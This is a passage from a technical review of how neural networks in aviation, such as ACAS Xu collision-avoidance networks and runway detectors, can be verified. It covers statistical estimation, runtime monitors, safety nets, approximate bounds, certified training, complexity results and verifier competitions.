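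The exact method had not finished after 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks tested, while RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes. There were therefore no exact figures to check RoMA against, although *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the impression that the two methods also agreed closely on these networks.

A different check is *CountingProVe*, a randomised method from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which uses a verifier to calculate a range that contains the true share of violations with at least 99 per cent confidence. Its developers had applied it to the same five networks and the same property, number 2 in the Reluplex study. That property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower.

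| ACAS Xu network | Violations, RoMA's estimate | Violations, CountingProVe's range |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.82% | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.76% | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 1.04% | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.91% | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.79% | 2.35% to 5.22% |

All five of RoMA's estimates fall within the ranges but near the lower ends, so either the estimates are slightly low or the upper bounds are loose. CountingProVe took about four hours per network.

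These comparisons support RoMA only for common failures. If 2 per cent of inputs violate a property, an engineer can run 1,000 random inputs and count the violations, which gives the rate to within about 0.9 percentage points without relying on a bell curve. RoMA's advantage is in estimating failures too rare to count, and none of these comparisons tests that.

The scores do not always follow a bell curve, either. Levy and colleagues changed single characters in sentences that a language model had to classify, and the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. RoMA still estimated that 94.44 per cent of the classifications were correct, close to the exact figure of 94.61 per cent, but the failures were again common ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA cannot support a formal certificate when the scores do not fit. They suggest narrowing the set of changes until the scores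 do fit, or checking every possible change if there are few enough.

### From one input to a whole category

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method from one input to a whole category, such as all images that contain a runway. It draws random inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. In the paper's tests, these averages differed significantly between categories, so a single average over all categories could hide a weak one.

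To bound the error of this average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. The danger is that the average overstates the network's robustness. To keep the probability of overstating it by more than t to at most α, the number of inputs needed is

n = ln(1/α)/(2t²).

This is about 23,000 inputs for a margin of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence. Levy and Perl propose the same procedure for a car's emergency braking system, with a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and recommend using the inequality to plan the amount of testing. But a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. At a billion inputs per second, that would take more than 70 years, and RoMA would have to run the network many times for each input. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative", present the braking system as a proof of concept, and report no measurements from it.

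### How many trials a rare failure takes

Simply counting failures takes fewer trials than Hoeffding's inequality, but still far too many for the strictest requirements. The 3/n rule for failure-free trials comes from the chance that a system with failure probability p passes n independent trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives, for small p,

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

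Xwing's cargo airline flew about 400 flights a week in 2023. If each flight counts as one trial, the fleet would need the following times:

| Ceiling per approach | Trials without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

A single failure raises the first number from 30,000 to about 47,000. If developers retrain the network to remove the fault, they have a new network and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

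The 3,488 real images that Durand and colleagues set aside for certification, which come from nine flights, fall well short of this. Even if each image were an independent trial and the network passed them all, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁴. Images from the same landing also resemble one another, so there are far fewer independent trials than images.

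In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they require impractically large amounts of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Still, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

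This objection does not rule out testing for the runway detector, because its ceiling of 10⁻⁴ requires no more than 30,000 simulated approaches, which a company can run. Plain testing is not enough for a network whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. In that case, the company must either learn more from each test or give the network a less critical job.

### What importance sampling takes on trust

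Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but only by adding assumptions. In the steep-approach example, the estimate of one failure in 2,000 assumes that the failure rate on normal approaches is zero, but 100 normal approaches without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent.

Bayesian safety validation fills such gaps with the surrogate, which assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar results. This is reasonable if failures form large, connected regions, as they mostly seem to for the runway detector, but small regions can go undetected. Under the assumptions of Moss and colleagues, the most likely conditions are a 3-degree glide slope close to the runway. A patch of failures there only 0.0125 degrees wide and 23 metres long would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴, which is the network's entire allowance. A search with 999 tests would probably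 miss it, and the surrogate would predict success throughout the patch. The detector may have no such patch, but the estimate can't rule one out. Levy and Perl warn of the same danger for RoMA and describe narrow failure regions as common in large networks.

For systems that behave randomly, Moss and colleagues calculate a 99 per cent confidence interval from the observed results. They report no interval for the runway detector, whose estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ comes from the surrogate. A regulator therefore cannot tell whether the true value might be 5 × 10⁻³ or 10⁻².

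This method also assumes that the simulator is realistic enough. A network may find every runway that X-Plane draws and still miss a real one with worn markings or patches of snow. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulation. Such flights could reveal a large difference, but confirming agreement at the level of 10⁻⁴ would again take tens of thousands of approaches. The two-parameter demonstration also leaves out weather, time of day, the aircraft's roll and differences between runways, though Moss and colleagues expect to be able to add them.

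### Catching errors in flight

A system can tolerate a less reliable network if something else catches its errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a monitor to do this by adapting a check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal.

Their network locates the four corners of the runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each. The monitor calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners would appear from there and compares them with the network's output. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the coordinates can be inconsistent with one another. If the mismatch is too large given the uncertainties, the monitor rejects the result.

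Valentin and colleagues tested this on 1,261 images by artificially moving the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The mismatch clearly separated these cases from the unaltered ones. But the monitor is less effective if the errors at the four corners are correlated, and it fails completely if the correlation is perfect. If the network shifts all four corners so that they match another possible aircraft position, the monitor detects no error.

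In principle, adding a monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a detector fails on at most one approach in 10,000 and a monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the detector's errors. Together they let an error through on at most one approach in ten million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million approaches, but demonstrating the two parts separately takes 30,000 approaches and 3,000 detector errors, all of which the monitor must catch. A simulator can supply errors in large numbers, but they must resemble those that occur in service, and testing with one artificial kind of error is not enough to show that they do.

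Durand and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they surround the network with other systems. Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, and fog could make two camera-based detectors fail at once. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for separately written versions of the same program, and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. Comparing the camera with satellite navigation is safer than comparing two cameras, because fog does not affect satellite signals.

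Another approach is to add a margin to the network's output. In many landing systems, one network draws a box around the runway and another finds the corners inside it, so the second network can't find a corner that the box cuts off. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each side of the predicted box falls short on a separate set of images, then enlarges later boxes by a margin that would have been sufficient for, say, 95 per cent of that set. Conformal prediction, the theory behind this, guarantees that new boxes will contain the whole runway about as often, provided the new images come from the same conditions as the old ones. The method doesn't need access to the network's weights or assume that its errors follow a bell curve. But it needs more images as the permitted error rate falls.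 A rate of 10⁻⁴ requires about 40,000 images to set the margin, because the method divides the permitted error among the four sides of the box.

### Safety nets

For collision avoidance, engineers can remove some of the network's errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified versions of the newest collision-avoidance system, ACAS X. As with ACAS Xu, the correct advice comes from a table too large for aircraft computers, so neural networks compress it. Christensen and colleagues run each network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

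The horizontal version has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries, and the vertical version has nine, each covering about four million. In the best designs, the networks gave the correct advice for at least 97 per cent of entries. The networks and their safety nets together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table in the horizontal version, and more than ten times less in the vertical version. The combined system gives the correct advice for every entry even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the safety net larger.

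Checking the networks at every entry in the table requires only their outputs, yet it gives a proof for those entries. The proof does not cover inputs between entries. An aircraft can be at any distance and angle, so its position will nearly always be one of these untested inputs. An earlier safety-net study addressed this by dividing a simplified version of the input space into 304,000 boxes and verifying the network's advice throughout each box. It used tools that read the network's weights, starting with DeepPoly and then using Reluplex and another exact solver for the boxes that DeepPoly could not decide.

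A runway detector cannot have a safety net of this kind, because no table lists the correct answer for every possible image. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images.

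## Do approximate bounds stay tight on large networks?

Only a verifier that reads the network's weights can guarantee a property for a whole set of images. Approximate verifiers can already run on large image classifiers, but their bounds are useful only if they are tight enough to prove the property.

### How the error grows

The size of the error term that DeepZ adds for an unstable neuron depends on the range of the neuron's weighted sum. Suppose the sum is centred on 3. If it can vary by 2 in either direction, it ranges from 1 to 5, so the neuron is always active and DeepZ adds no error. If it can vary by 4, it ranges from −1 to 7 and the error term has a size of 0.44. If it can vary by 8, the size is 1.72, nearly four times larger. A larger ε therefore widens the bounds by making more neurons unstable and by increasing the error at each one.

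The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up. Suppose a neuron receives inputs from 500 unstable neurons, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and a new error term of size 0.1. The verifier has to allow for all 500 errors shifting the neuron's value in the same direction, which widens its range by 500 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5 in each direction. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.11, but the verifier can't assume this because it has not ruled out an input for which all the errors add together.

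Wide bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. The two-neuron network's output is never negative, but DeepZ's range for it is −1 to 3. Applying another ReLU would leave the output unchanged, yet DeepZ would treat that ReLU as unstable and add an error term of 0.375. In a deep network this can happen at every layer. If each layer doubled the error, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

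### Small networks with wide input regions

The bounds can be too loose even for the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared DeepZ and DeepPoly with their own star-set method. A star set resembles a zonotope whose error terms must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities let it keep all three sides of the triangle around an unstable ReLU, whereas DeepPoly drops one side and DeepZ uses a parallelogram. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, and the method must solve linear optimisation problems to find the neurons' ranges.

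They ran the methods on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, all of which hold:

| Method | Proved | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 5 of 17 | about 0.05 to 0.1 s |
| DeepPoly | 6 of 17 | 5 to 6 s |
| Approximate star sets | 16 of 17 | 6 to 14 s |
| Exact star sets, on 90 processor cores | 17 of 17 | 6 s to 25 min |

Tran and colleagues rewrote DeepZ and DeepPoly inside their own tool, so the original programs might have done somewhat better or worse. A year later, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, checked two properties on all 45 networks. Each property holds on 42 of them. Zonotopes proved the first property on two networks and the second on one, while approximate star sets proved them on 29 and 32. DeepPoly never proved the second, and its count for the first is 19 in the paper's text but 10 in a table. In the earlier study, zonotopes had proved the first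 property on four networks rather than two. The exact counts are uncertain, but zonotopes did far worse than star sets in both studies.

These networks are tiny, so their size cannot explain the failures. The input regions are a more likely cause. In the first of the two properties, the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Katz and colleagues let both aircraft's speeds vary over about a fifth of their full ranges. Tran and colleagues also measured the largest ε each method could prove for one image of a handwritten digit. On a network with 140 neurons in five layers, DeepZ reached 0.00248, DeepPoly 0.00255 and approximate star sets 0.00269, while the exact limit was 0.0036. All four values are less than one brightness step out of 255.

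Depth seemed to matter more than the number of neurons in that test. The three approximate methods all reached the same ε on networks with a single hidden layer of 2,000 or 4,000 neurons, but they differed on every network with two or five layers. The test used only one image, so the evidence is weak, though the result fits the way errors build up from layer to layer.

When a network has few inputs, engineers can split a wide region into pieces and bound each one separately. Singh and colleagues did this with Scepter and DeepPoly for 80 stability properties of a small drone controller with six inputs. They solved all 80, each within 19 seconds, processing a median of more than six million pieces per second. Halving the range of every input gives 64 pieces for six inputs but about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image of a digit, so splitting fails when every pixel of an image can vary.

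### The convex relaxation barrier

Star sets did better because they enclose each ReLU more tightly, but there is a limit to how tight such enclosures can be. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods such as DeepZ and DeepPoly, which enclose each neuron's activation function separately in a convex shape. The smallest such shape for an unstable ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the best that triangles allow. Salman and colleagues also proved that an apparently different group of methods, which work on the dual form of the optimisation problem, cannot get past the same limit.

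They then computed that limit on real networks. For every hidden neuron, they solved two linear optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest weighted sum that the triangles in earlier layers allow. For every wrong label, they solved one more to see whether its score could exceed the correct label's. They tested fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers and several convolutional networks, on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

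One measure was the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of size at most ε. The table gives results for networks that classify digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It shows a range for the exact solver if the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best use of triangles | Upper bound, faster method |
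|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% to 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Designed for verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the fourth row, the faster method overstates the robust error by at least 37 percentage points. The best possible use of triangles reduces this overstatement by less than ten points. The remaining gap comes from the approach itself, so more computing power or a better choice of lines would not close it.

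Salman and colleagues also compared the largest ε they could prove safe with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each collection. The attack's ε was 1.5 to 5 times larger on digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times larger on the CIFAR-10 networks. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which does not always find the smallest harmful change.

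### Ways past the barrier

Triangles leave the upper bound for the two-neuron network at 3 instead of 2, because they relate the first neuron's activation to the sum x₁ + x₂ but ignore how much each input contributes. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relates each activation to the neuron's separate inputs. Since x₁ is at most 1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

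Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. This proof analyses each neuron separately, without splitting the problem into cases. However, the number of possible inequalities for a neuron grows exponentially with its number of inputs, so the method has to generate only those that improve the bound. In experiments, even its fast version gave better results than the best possible use of triangles.

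Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation, can account for how neurons in the same layer affect one another. Salman and colleagues note that it is sometimes tighter than the triangles and sometimes looser, and that in 2019 it worked only for ReLUs. Constrained zonotopes add inequalities to an ordinary zonotope, but according to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* they need a linear optimisation solver, which adds computation.

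The strongest current tools combine several of these ideas. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them, adds further inequalities, and considers the active and inactive cases of a neuron separately when the bounds are still too loose. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up this case-by-case search by using linear constraints to tighten the bounds on intermediate layers.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much these additions matter. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds with adjusted slopes, but never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat understates what plain bounds can do, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics chip and entered only 17 problem sets, while α,β-CROWN entered 24. The designers of some image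 problem sets had also removed the cases that basic linear bounds could prove.

### Memory

A zonotope can run out of memory before its bounds become too loose. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values. If all of them may vary independently, each needs its own error term, and a layer of one million activations needs

1.2 × 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹² coefficients.

At four bytes each, that is 4.8 terabytes, 60 times the memory of the 80-gigabyte graphics chip on which Singh and colleagues ran Scepter. This total excludes the terms that unstable neurons add.

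Most of these coefficients are zero in the early layers of a convolutional network, because each activation depends on only a small window of the image. With a window of three by three pixels and three colours, an activation has 27 nonzero coefficients, and a million activations need only 108 megabytes. A second layer of the same kind widens the window to five by five pixels and raises the total to 300 megabytes. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) speeds up DeepPoly by working out which earlier neurons can affect each neuron and computing only with those.

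The savings shrink with depth because the windows keep widening and a fully connected layer makes every activation depend on the whole image. Unstable neurons reduce the savings further. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a tool can store them once. But an approximate verifier multiplies those weights by slopes that differ from neuron to neuron, so it has to store separate results for each position. Singh and colleagues calculate that this takes 1,024 times as much storage for a layer with a 32 by 32 grid of positions.

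Scepter completed DeepPoly on VGG-16 but completed DeepZ only on networks up to ResNet18. The difference may come from how many coefficients each method must keep at once. DeepPoly works backwards from the neurons it is bounding, so a tool can process them in groups and discard each group's coefficients afterwards. DeepZ uses zonotopes, which need the coefficients of a whole layer to compute the next. In the same study, α,β-CROWN, another strong tool, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

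Memory use also depends on the property being verified. If the whole image becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, a single error term describes the change, so a layer of a million activations starts with only four megabytes of coefficients. But if 100,000 neurons are unstable, their error terms could take up 400 gigabytes in a later layer of the same size.

Merging error terms, as RAZeR does, saves memory but loses relations between neurons. In the two-neuron network, merging ε₂ with the new error term in each activation reduces the number of terms from four to three, but ε₂ no longer cancels, so the output range grows from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4]. Merging works best when there are many small terms, because it then saves a lot of memory and loosens the bounds only slightly.

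### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which uses boxes during training. If a layer's inputs lie within r of a centre c, its weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the table of weights with minus signs removed. At each training step, the program propagates a box of inputs centred on an image through the network and computes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for each other label. It then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case.

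Interval bounds, or boxes, are usually loose, but training a network with them favours weights that make them tighter. More recent methods such as MTL-IBP also include the network's errors on attacked images in the training goal, so developers can balance tight interval bounds against accuracy. They can then use a more precise verifier on the finished network.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate, because weights that keep the boxes small also limit how sharply the network can respond to its input. Salman and colleagues showed this for a related training method on the digit networks with 200 neurons. The network misclassified 2 per cent of unaltered digits after ordinary training, 4 per cent after training for verification at ε = 0.1, and 39 per cent after training at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3 the upper bound on the robust error was 60.2 per cent, very close to the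 exact value of 59.9, but the network made too many errors to be of much use.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for larger networks trained with MTL-IBP, which their developer calls state of the art. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which α,β-CROWN also proved robustness within 1,000 seconds per image.

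| Images | ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% |

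Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95 per cent standard accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.3 per cent of the images, so a better verifier could hardly improve the certified accuracy. Nearly all of the accuracy lost relative to ordinary classifiers is due to the networks themselves.

### Could an aircraft accept the loss?

The runway detector in the Xwing example is allowed to fail on at most one approach in 10,000. A detector that was wrong on 43 per cent of images, as the CIFAR-10 networks are at 8/255, would be far too unreliable to meet that limit from a single image. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing the runway in 11 images in a row would be just under 10⁻⁴. But errors on images of the same approach are not independent, so the real chance would be higher.

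The CIFAR-10 figures do not apply directly to a runway detector. A CIFAR-10 network sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten kinds of object, while a runway detector looks for one kind of object in a much larger picture. The loss also depends on ε, and a company that wanted to cover only slight sensor noise could choose a small ε. Even so, the loss at 2/255 is large for a change of two brightness steps, and the proof would not cover fog or snow on the runway.

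A company could instead fly an accurate network and use a certified one to check it. This could work for a function that can safely go without an answer, such as a cross-check on satellite navigation. But if the certified network is often wrong, it will also reject many correct answers.

A less accurate network that is easier to verify is more acceptable in collision avoidance, where a safety net like that of Christensen and colleagues could correct its errors at every table entry.

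## Must exact answers cost exponentially more as networks grow?

When its bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, but each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any method is fast on every network. The proof does not establish how hard exact verification is on the networks people actually train.

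### A logic formula as a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause has three terms, such as "a or b or c" or "not a or not b or c". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for solving 3-SAT would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

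Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. A simple version needs only one hidden layer and has one input per variable, which ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

1. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b or c", the neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). For "not a or not b or c", it computes ReLU(a + b − c − 1).
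2. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. The second output, y₂, checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Each variable a adds ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between.

The property to verify is that no input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 together. Any violation is a solution to the formula. With the two clauses above, for example, the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 and makes both clauses true. The second output is necessary because setting every input to one half gives y₁ = 1 for any formula, even one with no solution.

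A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Strictly, finding a violation is the NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a violation by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be enormous, as Marabou's certificates show.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even estimating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million would still show whether the largest output is zero or positive, and deciding that is already hard. Methods such as DeepZ are fast because they do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true values.

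### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness covers all possible networks, including those built from difficult logical formulas. Training adjusts weights to fit examples, so there is no particular reason to expect a trained network to resemble one of these. The theorem also concerns how verification time grows as networks grow without limit, and does not show that any particular network of 300 neurons, or of 300,000, is infeasible to verify.

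Verification tools can handle even some networks built from formulas. The 2026 verification competition included 100 such networks, constructed much as above from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools gave the right answer for all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

On the other hand, the theorem does not show that trained networks are easy, and only experiments can settle that.

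### Lower bounds that lost their premise

NP-completeness does not imply that solution time must grow exponentially. If fast methods for NP-complete problems do not exist, the time must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but it could still grow like 2^√n. For n = 100, 2^√n is about a thousand steps, while 2^n is about 10³⁰.

Researchers reached a stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The network built above has one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, and hard formulas need only a few clauses per variable. Under the hypothesis, exact verification would therefore take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

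Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to get a more detailed result. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most roughly nʰᵈ linear regions, and a program can go through them one at a time. This takes far too long if d is large, but perhaps a cleverer method could be fast whenever d is small. For example, with n = 1,000, d = 5 and one hidden layer, a method that took 2ᵈ × n² steps would need 32 million steps, while the network could have up to roughly 10¹⁵ regions.

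The proof that such a method is unlikely starts from a graph whose nodes have k different colours. The question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all linked to one another. The proof turns the graph into a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. For four colours, the largest output is either 10 or at most 9. A verifier that was fast for networks with few inputs would therefore find small groups fast, which nobody knows how to do. In technical terms, the verification problem is W[1]-hard. Under ETH, going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method.

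AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October, and the next day Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered, with a proof in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The latest version of the paper by Froese and colleagues is from September 2026, before these results.

| Result about exact verification | What it rests on | Since the refutation |
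|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation is NP-complete | A translation from 3-SAT | Stands |
| Estimating the largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard | A translation from a known hard problem | Stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | A translation from the graph problem | Stands, but there is less reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fast method |
| For a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | No longer supported |
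| For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers | ETH | No longer supported |
| The worst-case time is exponential in the number of neurons | ETH | No longer supported |

The last three results are no longer proven, but nobody has shown that they are false. The new algorithms do not directly give a faster verifier, because they solve logic formulas, and a formula describing all of a network's arithmetic would have far more variables than the network has neurons.

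OpenAI's algorithm would not help in practice even with a better translation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the better version of the algorithm, the formula must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store it.

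Nobody has proved that exact answers must take exponentially more computation as networks grow, even in the worst case. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network of practical size.

### Why unstable neurons matter more than size

A stable neuron does not require a split. If 20 neurons in a network of a million are unstable for the property being verified, there are at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. An ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unstable would have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

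Many combinations of active and inactive neurons are also impossible, especially in networks with few inputs. In a single layer of 50 neurons with two inputs, each neuron switches on along a straight line in the plane. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, although there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Doubling the layer to 100 neurons gives at most 5,051 regions, about four times as many. Widening a network is therefore much less of a problem than adding layers or inputs, which increases the exponent in nʰᵈ. For the dimensions of an ACAS Xu network, this formula still gives about 10⁵¹, so a verifier has to avoid examining most regions.

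It is possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from 1 to 5, so the neuron is always active and simply outputs z. An engineer could replace it with two neurons, because

z = 3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z).

Both new neurons are unstable. DeepZ would add an error term for each, and its range for z would widen from [1, 5] to [0, 6]. The tool Relusplitter similarly makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Its developers contributed 120 problems to the 2026 competition, using a mixture of original and altered networks. SuperSimple, the basic entry that never splits, settled 52 of them, while the two leading tools settled all 120.

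### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. To prove that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 2.5, it could proceed as follows:

1. Bounding the whole problem gives y ≤ 3, which is not enough.
2. The verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, it outputs 0, and the upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. This is at most 2, so the case is proved.
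3. If the first neuron is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second neuron too.
4. If both are active, y = 2x₁, and if only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, which completes the proof.

This takes three final cases instead of four. The saving can be far larger in a bigger network, because proving a case also proves every case it contains. With 40 unstable neurons, there are up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. The verifier ends with at most 2¹⁰, about a thousand, if the bounds always suffice once ten neurons are fixed, but it has to check every case if they never suffice until all 40 are fixed.

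α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, is named after two ways of tightening the bounds. The α refers to the lower line for an unstable neuron. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. DeepPoly chooses either 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, while α,β-CROWN adjusts α for each neuron with gradient ascent, a step-by-step search much like the one used in training. Every value of α in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the result is still sound.

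The β refers to what the verifier knows after a split. Suppose it has assumed that the first neuron is active and wants a lower bound on the output. The second neuron's output is at least 0, so y ≥ x₁ + x₂. Over the whole input square this could be as low as −2. But the first neuron is active only where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the verifier may subtract any non-negative multiple β of x₁ + x₂ and still have a valid lower bound:

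y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1, this gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier searches for good values of β as it does for α.

Both methods mainly multiply large tables of numbers, which graphics chips can do very quickly and for many cases at once. Reluplex, by contrast, had to run a simplex search for each case. α,β-CROWN still passes some smaller networks to a conventional optimiser after tightening the bounds on their hidden neurons. It can also split the range of other activation functions, such as sigmoid.

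Which neuron a verifier splits affects how many cases remain. NeVer2, a tool that Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, splits unstable neurons in early layers or those whose linear approximation encloses the largest area. Using each split more fully also helps. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clip-and-Verify, which does this, more than halved both the problem size and the running time when α,β-CROWN verified the stability of neural controllers.

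### The competition record

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The ACAS Xu checks, some of which originally took days or never finished, now have a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled all 186 of them in 2026. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, since those tools ran on a machine with a graphics chip.

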